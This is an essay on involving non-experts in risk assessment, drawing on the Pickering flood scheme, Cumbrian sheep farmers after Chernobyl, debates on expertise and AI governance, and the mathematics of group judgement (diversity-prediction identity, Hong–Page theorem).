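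However, the partnership was assessing its own scheme, using evidence from one storm and no comparison town. The hydrologists had to estimate how large the flood would have been without the scheme, and the half-and-half split is especially sensitive to that estimate. They based the split on how much water had entered the storage area, so the dams and trees appear to have been credited with the rest of the reduction. For example, if the hydrologists estimated a total reduction of 18% and attributed 9 percentage points to the storage area, they would credit the dams and trees with the other 9. If the total were really 12%, the dams and trees would have contributed only 3 points.

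An earlier near-flood shows how hard such effects are to detect. In November 2012, before the clay bank existed, many residents expected the town to flood, and when it didn't, they believed the dams and trees had prevented it. Nisbet and colleagues analysed the flow data but could not tell whether the residents were right.

Boxing Day was also a fairly mild test. Jeremy Walker, who chaired the partnership, said that the measures "were not fully tested" and would not be enough for rainfall on the scale of 2007. The BBC's *Pickering leaky dams flood prevention scheme 'a success'* reports that the Environment Agency wanted more tests and warned that the scheme would not work in extreme rainfall. The claim that the yearly risk is now below 4% therefore still depends mainly on modelling.

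### What came from the group

Jeff Pacey, the Environment Agency's catchment manager for the area, called the research project "very much a catalyst for our bid to Defra". He said it had provided background information, technical support and public support for upstream storage, and that the group's model and the key bund sites it identified had saved the later project significant money. He added that the work had "enabled us to improve our relationship with the community in Pickering". The researchers published his statement as evidence of their own impact, but it deserves some weight because the group had challenged the Agency's plans.

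The group's largest contribution was to revive the idea of storing water upstream, which the consultants had rejected in 2003, but the form of the storage changed. In *Slowing the Flow* (Walker, 2015), the chairman explains that modelling showed the smaller measures could not give the town the protection it wanted, and that the partners then considered options from many small ponds to a single reservoir. Standard hydraulic models also showed that the beck had cut such a deep channel that floodwater would not reach storage areas beside it unless something held back the flow.

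The engineers' single large embankment with a concrete control looks more like the reservoirs the consultants had modelled than the string of small dams the group had proposed. It provides 120,000 cubic metres of storage, compared with 8,000 to 9,000 from the woodland measures and about 500 from the moors and farms. The engineers designed it to meet the 4% target on its own. However, its location on the main beck supports the group's criticism that earlier studies had put the storage on a minor tributary.

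The structures closest to the group's design are two experimental timber bunds in the valley of the River Seven, where they don't protect Pickering. Each is a wall of stacked logs 1.5 metres high across the floodplain and cost about £5,000. The larger holds 3,600 cubic metres of water, so 34 like it would match the clay bank's capacity for about £170,000. But building them would require 34 suitable sites and the landowners' agreement, and the logs would eventually need replacing. When Walker wrote in 2015, no large flood had tested either bund.

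The leaky dams and new woodland were mainly the foresters' addition. Forest Research hired the group's two modellers, Odoni and Lane, to work out where to put them. They used OVERFLOW, a program that came out of the same research project, and describe the results in *Assessment of the impact of upstream land management measures on flood flows* (2010).

OVERFLOW divides the valley into squares and calculates how long rain falling on each one takes to reach a bridge in Pickering. It then adds up the water due in each interval to get the river's flow over time. A log dam makes its stretch of stream rougher, which delays the water passing through it. Water from the farthest moors takes 25 hours or more to reach the town, while most water from the lower half of the valley arrives in under 15. Slowing a stream near the town can therefore make its floodwater arrive at the same time as floodwater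 from farther away. Members of the group had raised this danger in 2008, and the model identified the streams where it applied.

In simulations of the 2007 flood, eight arrangements of dams and planting cut the peak by between 0.8 and 3 cubic metres a second. For two smaller floods in November 2000, they cut it by only 0.1 to 1.5. The modelling of bunds, the group's main proposal, was still under development, so these runs tested only the foresters' additions.

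The simulations also give a rough check on the Boxing Day figures. Odoni and Lane ran some cases with only about 100 dams in the main forest, closer to the 129 that the partners eventually built in the Pickering Beck valley. In those cases the largest cut for the 2000 floods was 0.8 from a peak of 18.9, or about 4%. The partnership credited the upstream measures with half of a 15 to 20% reduction, roughly twice as much. The storms were different and the simulations left out the work on moors and farms, so both figures could be right, but the gap is another reason to be cautious about the upstream share.

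Pickering might have got a scheme like this without a competency group. An official review of the 2007 floods had called for more work with natural processes, and Defra funded two other projects in the same round. In Calderdale, in West Yorkshire, a volunteer flood group that formed after the 2015 floods installed between 170 and 190 leaky dams in 18 months, though it had Pickering's example to follow and advice from someone involved there. Pickering had no such example in 2008, and its only worked-out plan was for walls that the government would not fund. The competency group is probably why the town had an alternative to put forward when Defra asked.

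### Uckfield, the Kennet and Corbridge

The same research team ran its second group in Uckfield, East Sussex, from September 2008 to May 2009. Five to eight residents met the researchers every two months and worked with flood models, as at Pickering. According to *Competency Groups*, another page on the project's website, the dispute was less heated until it was revived by news that the town did not qualify for flood-defence money.

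The work persuaded members of the Uckfield Flood Forum that large engineering schemes such as a reservoir were impractical. Their interest in alternatives gave momentum to a tree-planting project that started in 2012 and later became the Sussex Flow Initiative. Durham University's modelling had suggested that measures along the River Uck could together cut the flood peak by up to 12 cubic metres a second. By 2016 the initiative had planted 8 hectares of woodland and 3 kilometres of hedgerow and built ten woody dams. But Manning-Jones, Williams and Southgate (2020), in *Sussex Flow Initiative*, list the protection this gives as "not yet known". They also found that putting the modelling results into practice was far more complex than the model suggested.

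The Uckfield project had trouble partly because of how it chose sites. It used a "top 20" list from the model to decide which landowners to approach, according to the Woodland Trust's *Focusing on flow in Sussex* (2016). One site turned out to be a fishery, and some owners had no interest in making changes. At Pickering, residents had supplied this kind of practical information while the modellers were still choosing sites. Land ownership also mattered. Defra's project went to Pickering partly because public bodies owned a relatively large amount of the land there, whereas the Uckfield project depended on private owners.

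Both towns had a dispute for the researchers to work with. A group on the River Kennet, in southern England, tested whether the method works without one. The group was part of MaRIUS, a research project on drought and water scarcity. Scientists met six times over twelve months with conservationists, amateur naturalists and other residents, and together they used computer models to examine how water companies and regulators manage the river. The organisers had not known whether anyone would join without a controversy, or whether the group could add anything where a rivers trust was already active. They report in MaRIUS's *Environmental Competency Group* that people did take part, and that the group connected water management with local planning and produced knowledge relevant to future development. These findings show that the method is feasible without a dispute, but they do not include any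 decision that changed as a result.

The Corbridge group, in Northumberland, was smaller and only loosely based on the Pickering model. In December 2015 the Tyne overtopped recently improved defences there and flooded about 70 properties. Many residents had received warnings but trusted the defences, and some had moved their belongings to places that turned out to be too low. The following summer, six members of the local flood action group and one researcher, a former flood manager, met three times to work out what a useful warning would contain. They wanted forecasts of the river's height and a way to convert them into the depth of water in their homes.

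The researcher turned their ideas into prototypes, and the group chose and refined four of them:

- a map showing how gauges across the whole river system are responding to rain
- a screen on which users can follow several gauges at once
- a map of how the 2015 flood developed, including where the defences overtopped
- a tool that shows the likely extent and depth of flooding at a chosen river level

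A wider focus group liked the designs but disagreed with the original members about the purpose of the third design. The focus group saw it as a way to have better-informed conversations with the Environment Agency rather than to prepare for a flood. The study did not test whether any of the designs would make people act sooner or lose less in a real flood.

### Criticisms and replies

Independent criticism of competency groups is scarce. The closest is *Community action on natural flood management* (2021), for which Garvey and Paavola interviewed 20 officials, academics, consultants and flood group members in 2018, mostly about Pickering and Calderdale. Many of their findings concern community flood groups in general, but they apply to any group that relies on volunteers.

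Interviewees described the members of such groups as middle-class, largely retired and often already active in the community. One called recruitment "preaching to the converted", and another warned that organisers can wrongly think they have the whole community represented. People in Pickering and Calderdale did not see this as an obstacle. But Garvey and Paavola interviewed no landowners, who might have been less content because upstream storage needs their land.

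The method's inventors reply that they did not mean the groups to be representative. Landström and colleagues write that they wanted to take science out of the institutions that normally manage flood risk and to change how scientists work, not to feed residents' knowledge into formal decisions. This is a good answer for a research project, but it is less satisfactory once a group's proposal attracts public money and leads to flooding on someone's pasture. At Pickering, other processes made up for the lack of representation, because the storage area needed planning permission, agreements with landowners and a decision by elected councillors.

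The reply also makes success harder to define. If the groups were not meant to influence decisions, a lower flood peak is a bonus rather than a test of the method. Yet the University of Oxford cites the Pickering scheme to argue that the research showed the method was effective.

The method has also had few trials. With only four small groups in different circumstances, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the skill of particular researchers or the luck of Defra's call for bids. In their part of Whatmore's conference introduction, the modellers Lane and Odoni accept that their models were made for particular places and cannot simply be moved, but argue that every model has to be made to work for a particular place and time. OVERFLOW partly supports this. The modellers could use it at Uckfield only after setting it up for the new valley, and the practical knowledge that Pickering's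 residents had contributed was not carried over.

The groups also depended on universities. Researchers started all four, and at Pickering they supplied the modelling skills, the administration and much of the credibility. One flood-group member told Garvey and Paavola that a university's involvement "gives you that kudos", so that officials cannot ignore the group. Towns without a willing university or retired engineers may struggle to do the same. One response has been a technique called community modelling, which needs fewer resources. A small group of residents and a modeller use free, standard software and deliberately build links with decision-makers. However, this approach lacks the purpose-built model and the distance from officials that helped the Pickering group win residents' trust.

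## Why should people who are not experts take part in assessing risk?

The residents of Pickering knew things that helped the flood scientists, such as that a farmer had altered the river where some of the data came from. They also lived in the town that flooded, and many people would think that reason enough to include them even if they had known nothing useful. It matters which reason an organiser has in mind, because a good objection to one may not apply to the other.

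Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, sorted the reasons for public participation into three kinds around 1990. The substantive argument is that lay people can judge risk as soundly as experts, so including them improves decisions. The normative argument is about fairness, since leaving risk decisions to specialists conflicts with democratic ideals. The instrumental argument is that people are more likely to accept a decision as legitimate if they had a part in it. Opponents can use the same three grounds to argue that participation makes decisions worse, less fair or more contentious.

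*Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (Fiorino, 1989) describes a "participatory dilemma". Americans expected to influence decisions about hazards such as toxic waste, but at the national level, interest groups and professional campaigners did most of the participating.

The argument that public participation leads to better decisions contains two separate claims. The first is that lay people know things experts don't. The second is that every assessment involves value judgements, on which scientific training gives nobody special authority.

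### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known evidence for lay knowledge comes from the Lake District in northern England. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers there about the official response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, which farmers could manage because few of their lambs would be ready to sell before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. It covered about 500 Cumbrian farms at first and 150 after three months, and those 150 were still under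 restriction when Wynne published the study.

The prediction failed because the scientists' model was based on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile. Grass took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. The scientists worked this out only over the next two years.

Meanwhile they gave advice that farmers could see was wrong. They told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, although valley grass was so scarce that, in one farmer's words, it would "be reduced to a desert in days". They also advised farmers to delay selling until the contamination fell. Some farmers who waited missed the deadline for selling and so lost their compensation.

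The clearest case was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on fenced plots, put sheep on each plot and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would become less healthy behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

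The farmers were less reliable on where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had concealed much of what happened. Scientists answered that the ratio of two caesium isotopes identified the source. One isotope decays much faster than the other, so the ratio rises with age. It was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in typical Sellafield material. The scientists presented this as conclusive, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who suspected that some of the caesium had been there for years were therefore right, though those who thought none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong. Farmers had also asked what the caesium levels on the high fells were before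 1986, which was a good question, but the agriculture ministry replied with figures for other dates and places.

The study supports only a limited claim about lay knowledge. Farmers corrected the scientists on sheep, grass and the farming year, but Wynne does not say they spotted the mistake about soil, which did the most damage. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the soil problem and warned the government, but that physicists dominated the official advice. If the ecologists are right, a wider range of scientists would have done more to prevent that mistake than a panel of farmers.

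Wynne's explanation is that the scientists threatened the farmers' social identity by ignoring their skill. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questions how much this adds to the account. The failed experiment is useful evidence whichever of them is right.

### Lay knowledge or uncertified expertise?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) accept most of this account but deny that it supports participation by the general public. They argue that the farmers were experts without certificates, because they had years of experience with hill sheep on mildly radioactive grassland and very few other people did. Collins and Evans call such people "experience-based experts" and reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms.

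Collins and Evans worry about what they call the "Problem of Extension". Sociologists had shown that people outside official science could improve technical decisions, but not how far participation should widen. Collins and Evans would limit it to people with relevant experience. A physicist who has never studied caesium in soil would then have no more technical authority over Cumbrian sheep than a shopkeeper. Both would still have political rights as citizens, which Collins and Evans treat separately.

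Collins and Evans also explain how experts in different fields can work together. "Contributory expertise" is enough knowledge to add something to a field, and "interactional expertise" is enough to hold a useful conversation with the people in it. Only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field. The farmers didn't have to learn radiochemistry, because the scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them. Where scientists will not do this, Collins and Evans suggest a go-between who understands both sides, such as a scientist from an environmental group.

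For the welfare agency's fraud tool, this argument supports consulting caseworkers who have read thousands of claims, and claimants who can explain why an honest person's income might look irregular. It gives no reason to consult a citizen chosen by lottery who has never dealt with the benefits system.

Wynne (2008) replies that Collins and Evans, among others, have misread the work, and asks whether such disputes are about knowledge or about the public's concerns and what an issue means to people. If residents would have asked a different question from the officials, having better-qualified people answer the officials' question will not help them.

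Admitting only people with relevant experience is also difficult in practice, because organisers may not know what is relevant until someone mentions it. The ministry's scientists did not know that fences mattered, and nobody in Pickering would have known to look for someone who knew about an altered riverbank. This is a reason to recruit fairly widely among people close to a hazard, though not a reason to recruit from the whole population.

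Formal experts can have gaps in their knowledge too. A cyber-security specialist who works on machine learning in vehicles described a braking system with between 18 and 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the brakes said in interviews, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle." This is one specialist's account, but it shows that a qualified person can sign off a system without knowing what is in it. It does not show that drivers would have known better. The engineers needed to hear from whoever had supplied or programmed the sensors. However, medical device developers interviewed for the same research traced other risks to what users do and how they organise their work, and users are well placed to describe both.

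### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

Even an assessor who had all the available knowledge about a hazard would often have to act before the evidence was complete. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a probability p that a harm is real. If it acts and there was no harm, it has raised a false alarm, at a cost F. If it does nothing and the harm was real, the cost is M, for a missed harm. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

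p > F / (F + M)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

In the trial, the fraud tool seemed to flag single parents more often than others, but the sample was too small to be sure. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30% chance that the pattern is real. An official who thinks delaying the tool would be as bad as letting it discriminate would stop only if the chance were above 50%, so the official will go ahead. A single parent who thinks discrimination would be nine times as bad as delay would stop at anything above 10%, so the parent will want to stop. They agree on the facts but disagree about how much worse discrimination is than delay. A statistician has no special authority to settle whether it is more than about 2.3 times as bad,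 the ratio at which the threshold for stopping is 30%.

Estimating the costs may also require local knowledge. In Cumbria, a three-week ban in June was a cheap precaution because farmers had few lambs to sell, but an indefinite ban was far more expensive because the flocks would run out of grass. Officials who didn't understand the farming year could not have estimated F sensibly.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this argument in 1953. He claimed that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do.

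Jeffrey's division of labour would improve much current practice. A developer that rates a risk "low" without giving a probability has mixed its estimate with its own view of what matters. But the division is never perfect. To arrive at 30%, the statistician had to decide which claims to leave out of the trial and what to count as a false flag, and could not put every such choice to a public meeting.

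The rule also simplifies by assuming that acting prevents the whole harm and that the same people bear both F and M. In the example, taxpayers would pay for the delay, while single parents would suffer the discrimination. The formula therefore hides a further value judgement about whether a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another.

### Can the public judge risk?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, agrees that values belong in risk decisions but doubts the public's grasp of the facts. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, he argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and that when an outcome frightens them, they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He thinks governments should respond to citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes, because governments that follow public opinion may spend heavily on a small but vivid danger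 and neglect a larger, less vivid one.

In a standard example, people tend to worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, although radon poses the greater risk. Fiorino (1989) denies that this is irrational. On this view, lay people also care about social consequences that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as the damage a waste site might do to a community.

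Both explanations could be true of different people, or of the same person. Telling residents the figures could help distinguish them. Those who had thought the waste site deadlier than radon may change their minds, which would suggest they had been mistaken. Others may accept the figures and still object to having other people's waste imposed on them, which is a matter of values. An opinion poll does not usually distinguish the two, so Sunstein's criticism applies more strongly to polls than to methods that give people time and information.

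Expert estimates involve judgement too. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), argues that emotion, ideology and values influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Slovic adds that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power", because different definitions rank different solutions first. For example, in the same trial, the fraud tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, which sounds tolerable, but 86% of the people it flags are honest, which sounds dreadful. Whoever chooses between these figures strongly influences what happens next.

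Sunstein's objection is still a good one when the question is how likely something is. If a trial finds that the tool flags 5% of honest claims, and people at a public meeting feel the figure must be 40%, their feeling is not evidence that the trial is wrong. They may have good reasons to question how the trial was run, but they would have to give those reasons.

### A say for those affected

The fairness argument, in its most common form, is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The argument does not depend on what they know. It is easy to apply when a council wants to flood a particular field, but much harder to apply to AI.

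One difficulty is that a decision about a powerful general-purpose model may affect almost everyone alive. The principle then gives billions of people a claim to take part, and does little to help an organiser choose twelve panel members. Another is that nobody may know who is affected until the assessment is finished. Single parents would have no reason to come forward if they had not heard that the tool might treat them differently. An organiser could give more say to people with more at stake, so that a claimant who might lose a month's rent has more influence than a taxpayer who might lose a few pence. But the organiser would first have to estimate the stakes, which is part of what the assessment is for.

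The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), which makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because much of AI is not the kind of thing that needs democratic legitimation.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist to govern such matters.
- Participation uses a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
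- It is morally short-sighted, and creates new oversights and moral problems.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand.

Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than add new layers of participation.

The objection about legitimation is stronger for some systems than for others. The case for giving non-experts a say is strongest when a system is used to exercise state power over people who have no alternative, as when a welfare agency stops the income of a claimant who cannot go to another agency. The case is weaker for film recommendations, since the company has no public authority and viewers can ignore results they dislike.

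The objection that public participation duplicates existing institutions depends on how well those institutions work. Legislatures can decide in general how much wrongful suspicion to tolerate in the search for fraud, but they will rarely examine a particular tool. Fiorino's participatory dilemma was that formal channels existed but ordinary people seldom got to use them. Himmelreich's proposal might address that problem better than a series of panels, since an agency with a proper appeals process and a duty to answer questions would serve every claimant, not only those who volunteered for a panel.

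Members of the flood groups were often retired and middle-class, which gives some support to the point about time and money. Paying people to take part would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Some of these objections don't apply to a competency group, because it involves only a few people in a single dispute and doesn't claim to speak for the public. For the same reason, the fairness argument can't be used to justify one. Elections, rights of appeal or a citizens' assembly come closer to achieving fairness.

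### Post-normal science

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz combined the arguments from knowledge and values in a theory they called post-normal science. Their best-known article, from 1993, is about situations in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". In "normal" science, researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept, and in "normal" policy-making, officials can safely act on the answers. Neither works well when the science is unsettled and people disagree about what is at stake.

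Scientists usually check one another's work through peer review. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed an "extended peer community", in which everyone concerned about the issue helps to judge the quality of the evidence, rather than its truth. Members would ask whether the uncertainties are openly stated and whether the evidence is good enough for its purpose, as the Cumbrian farmers did when they asked for measurements from before 1986.

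In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Claudia Amodio applies the theory to the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Amodio objects that this treats AI as a finished product that someone can certify as safe, although the same system may behave differently in a new setting or after an update. The Act requires a risk management system only for AI systems it designates as high-risk, not for others that become dangerous through misuse. According to Amodio, the Act's only explicitly precautionary measure is its ban on systems with unacceptable risks.

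Much of the detail is left to technical standards, and industry takes the lead in writing them. Amodio argues that this process is political as well as technical, because it settles whose expertise counts and which harms regulators will notice. Setting an acceptable error rate in a standard, for instance, in effect means choosing a ratio of F to M. Amodio would open the process to more kinds of people, and suggests tools from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, as a model. In one, which UNESCO is piloting in 50 countries, steering committees from government, business, universities and civil society review a country's readiness for AI. Another assesses the ethical impact of particular systems, and includes consulting the people they may affect.

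The criticism of standards is persuasive, but the remedy is less clear. A steering committee of this kind consists of stakeholders, and may include nobody whom an AI system has harmed. "Everyone with a concern for the issue" also sets no limit on membership, so the Problem of Extension remains. The theory's own conditions conflict too, since urgent decisions leave little time to assemble a community, and the Pickering group took a year to reach a proposal.

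### The case for democratising existential risk

In *Democratising Risk*, a chapter that updates a 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that participation is most needed for the most extreme dangers. Their subject is existential risk studies, the field concerned with human extinction and other permanent catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. Participation also seems hardest to justify for these dangers, which nobody has experienced and few people study.

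Cremer and Kemp object mainly to how the field defines existential catastrophe. They trace the most influential definitions to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as any outcome in which humanity permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, but so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not put the two in the same category. They call the outlook behind the definition "techno-utopian" and argue that it belongs to a small and unusual group.

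The definition affects policy because it changes how harmful people consider a false alarm. For someone who thinks stagnation is a catastrophe, halting the development of advanced AI has an enormous F, so the evidence of danger would have to be very strong. Someone content with today's technology would assign a modest F and accept much weaker evidence. Cremer and Kemp point out that *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, ranks AI as the largest such risk this century but recommends research into safe AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development.

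The threshold rule also has a weakness when the stakes are extreme. If M is a trillion times F, the rule requires acting on any danger with a probability above about one in a trillion, and someone can always imagine such a danger. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test to keep the field from spending its effort on highly improbable events. They do not say how plausible a danger would have to be, and deciding that is another value judgement.

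They give three reasons for democratising the field. First, the future of humanity is a shared project, so excluding people's views of it needs a compelling justification. Second, they argue that diverse groups make better judgements than uniform ones, though this needs testing against evidence from actual groups. Third, requiring democratic approval guards against extreme measures. One of their examples is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses as a way to stop individuals from using devastating technologies. An authoritarian government could easily abuse such surveillance. They would put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and wait for ordinary citizens to approve them.

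The argument about definitions is the strongest. It relies only on the observation that experts have built contestable values into the question, so it holds even if the public cannot forecast extinction. The safeguard argument is weaker as a case for new forms of participation. Its main evidence is that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, but they do this mainly through elections, courts and a free press rather than citizens' panels. The fairness argument also has a gap, because most of the people whom extinction would affect have not been born, and voters today may neglect them. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, would raise this objection.

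Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from its ethics, as far as possible. This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour and would leave much of the technical work with specialists, though a more varied group of them.

### Acceptance

Officials often find the prospect of public acceptance the most appealing reason for participation, because opposition can delay a project for years. The Pickering case provides some evidence of this benefit, since the Environment Agency's local manager said the group's work had improved relations with the town.

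Cumbria shows why acceptance is hard to produce on demand. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the scientists about Chernobyl, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. They were judging the scientists by the record, going back almost thirty years, of the institutions the scientists seemed to belong to. A few well-run meetings would not have changed that record. *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that scientific rigour and public participation can coexist peacefully only where trust and a sense of community already exist.

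Participation can also increase conflict. Fiorino warned that genuine deliberation may create controversy because it makes people face painful choices. He added that the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s had often replaced discussion with lawsuits.

Public acceptance of a decision is only worth having if the decision is good. An agency that persuaded claimants to trust a badly biased tool would make matters worse. Acceptance is therefore a poor reason to hold a consultation whose result is already fixed, but a better reason to involve people whose cooperation a measure needs. The Cumbrian restrictions relied on farmers to gather sheep from open fells for testing, and upstream flood storage relies on landowners.

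### Which reasons apply to which step

Each argument survives its critics for some steps of a risk assessment and not for others. For the welfare agency, the result would look something like this:

| Step | Reason that holds up best | Whom to involve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying harms | Knowledge, and values in deciding what counts as a harm | Caseworkers, claimants who have been through a fraud check, and others who answer an open invitation |
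| Estimating likelihood | Knowledge, where people have relevant experience | Statisticians, with caseworkers and claimants to question the data and explain odd cases |
| Judging severity | Values | Claimants and their families, along with people who would bear the cost of undetected fraud |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Values and fairness | Elected politicians, perhaps advised by a citizens' assembly |
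| Choosing measures | Knowledge and acceptance | The caseworkers who would carry out a second check and the claimants who would have to wait for it |

A competency group suits the first two steps best, because its members have time to examine the data and pointing out an error requires no mandate. It could also describe the harms in enough detail for others to judge how severe they are. But someone the public can vote out should decide whether to let 4,950 honest people lose a month's money so that the agency can catch 800 frauds.

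## Do small mixed groups judge better than experts alone?

Cremer and Kemp's argument that diverse groups judge better than uniform ones is easiest to check when the judgement is a number. If several people guess a quantity and someone averages the guesses, the accuracy of the average depends on how far off each person was and on how much they differed from one another. The relationship is exact:

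(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is each member's guess and c is the average guess. The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how widely the guesses differ.

Suppose a fraud tool will wrongly flag 10% of honest claims, and three groups try to guess that figure in advance:

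| Guesses (%) | Average guess | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 18 | 11 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 14 | 16.67 | 0.67 | 16 |
| 6, 9, 18, 30 | 15.75 | 120.25 | 87.19 | 33.06 |

In the top row, the individual squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. But some members guess too low and another too high, so averaging their guesses cancels most of the error. The people who guess 13, 14 and 15 are more accurate on average, but they all guess too high, and averaging removes almost none of their error. Experts with similar training can make the same kind of mistake. After Chernobyl, for example, the government's scientists relied on a model based on the wrong soil.

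The identity does not show that adding different people makes a group more accurate. The bottom row adds a fourth member, who guesses 30, to the group in the top row. The variance more than triples, but the members' average squared error grows even more, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 33. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that both terms depend on the same guesses, so we cannot assume that the average error will stay the same when the variance increases.

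A newcomer helps if their error offsets the group's errors. Someone who guessed 2 would be less accurate than anyone in the middle row, but would bring that group's average down from 14 to 11. This is the best mathematical case for including people who know less than the experts, but it depends on their errors offsetting the group's, and an organiser can rarely know in advance whether they will.

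The group's squared error can never exceed its members' average squared error, but it can exceed the best member's. In the middle row, the person who guessed 13 did better than the group, and an organiser who knew who the best member was could have asked only that person.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Assessing a risk also involves solving problems, such as working out how a system might fail. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page used a computer simulation and a theorem to argue that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best individual performers.

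*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation, which uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Higher points stand for better answers. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 12. A solver with that list at point 112 checks point 115 and moves there if it is higher. It then tries a step of 7, then 12, then 3 again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped.

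Across 1,000 random rings, teams of the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53, and teams of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team did better 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on any one ring tended to be alike. On one ring, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others were often little help.

The theorem reaches a similar conclusion from these main assumptions:

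- Everyone ranks the possible answers in the same order, and one answer is best.
- No member ever makes an answer worse.
- Each member working alone sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best answer.
- Whenever the current answer is not the best, someone in the pool can improve it.
- There is a single best performer, and many copies of that performer achieve no more than one.

Romaniega illustrates this with an example of four answers, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. The best solver can improve 25 to 50 and 75 to 100, but gets stuck at 50. A weaker solver can only improve 50 to 75. Starting from 25, the two together reach 100, which neither could do alone.

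In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrated this with a pool of six solvers, where each throw of a die picks one. A random team picked by fifty throws will almost certainly include every solver, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. The rival team is the best fifty picks from ten thousand throws. Those throws will pick the best solver more than fifty times, so this team is fifty copies of one solver, which the assumptions make no better than a single copy. The random team therefore wins, but someone recruiting people cannot pick the same person more than once. Thompson also showed that the published theorem was false as stated, because it needed the further condition that no two answers are equally good.

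*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that Thompson's criticisms are wrong or irrelevant and reflect a misunderstanding of how social scientists use mathematics. The reply has some force, since a simple model can still make a useful point, but Hong and Page's assumptions are demanding. Romaniega drops the rule that nobody makes an answer worse, and has the discussion stop when two members keep undoing each other's changes. A team chosen for ability then beats a more diverse team in which just one member makes one answer worse. Romaniega's result follows as directly from its assumptions as Hong and Page's does, so it is better evidence that the assumptions matter than that ability always wins.

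Grim and colleagues found that the simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. On a completely random ring, solvers who do well on one problem are no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in height, some solvers did well on one ring after another, as real experts do. Teams of the best solvers then scored slightly higher than random teams, 0.760 to 0.756 in one setting. Random teams regained the lead when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths, but smaller team sizes favoured teams of the best solvers.

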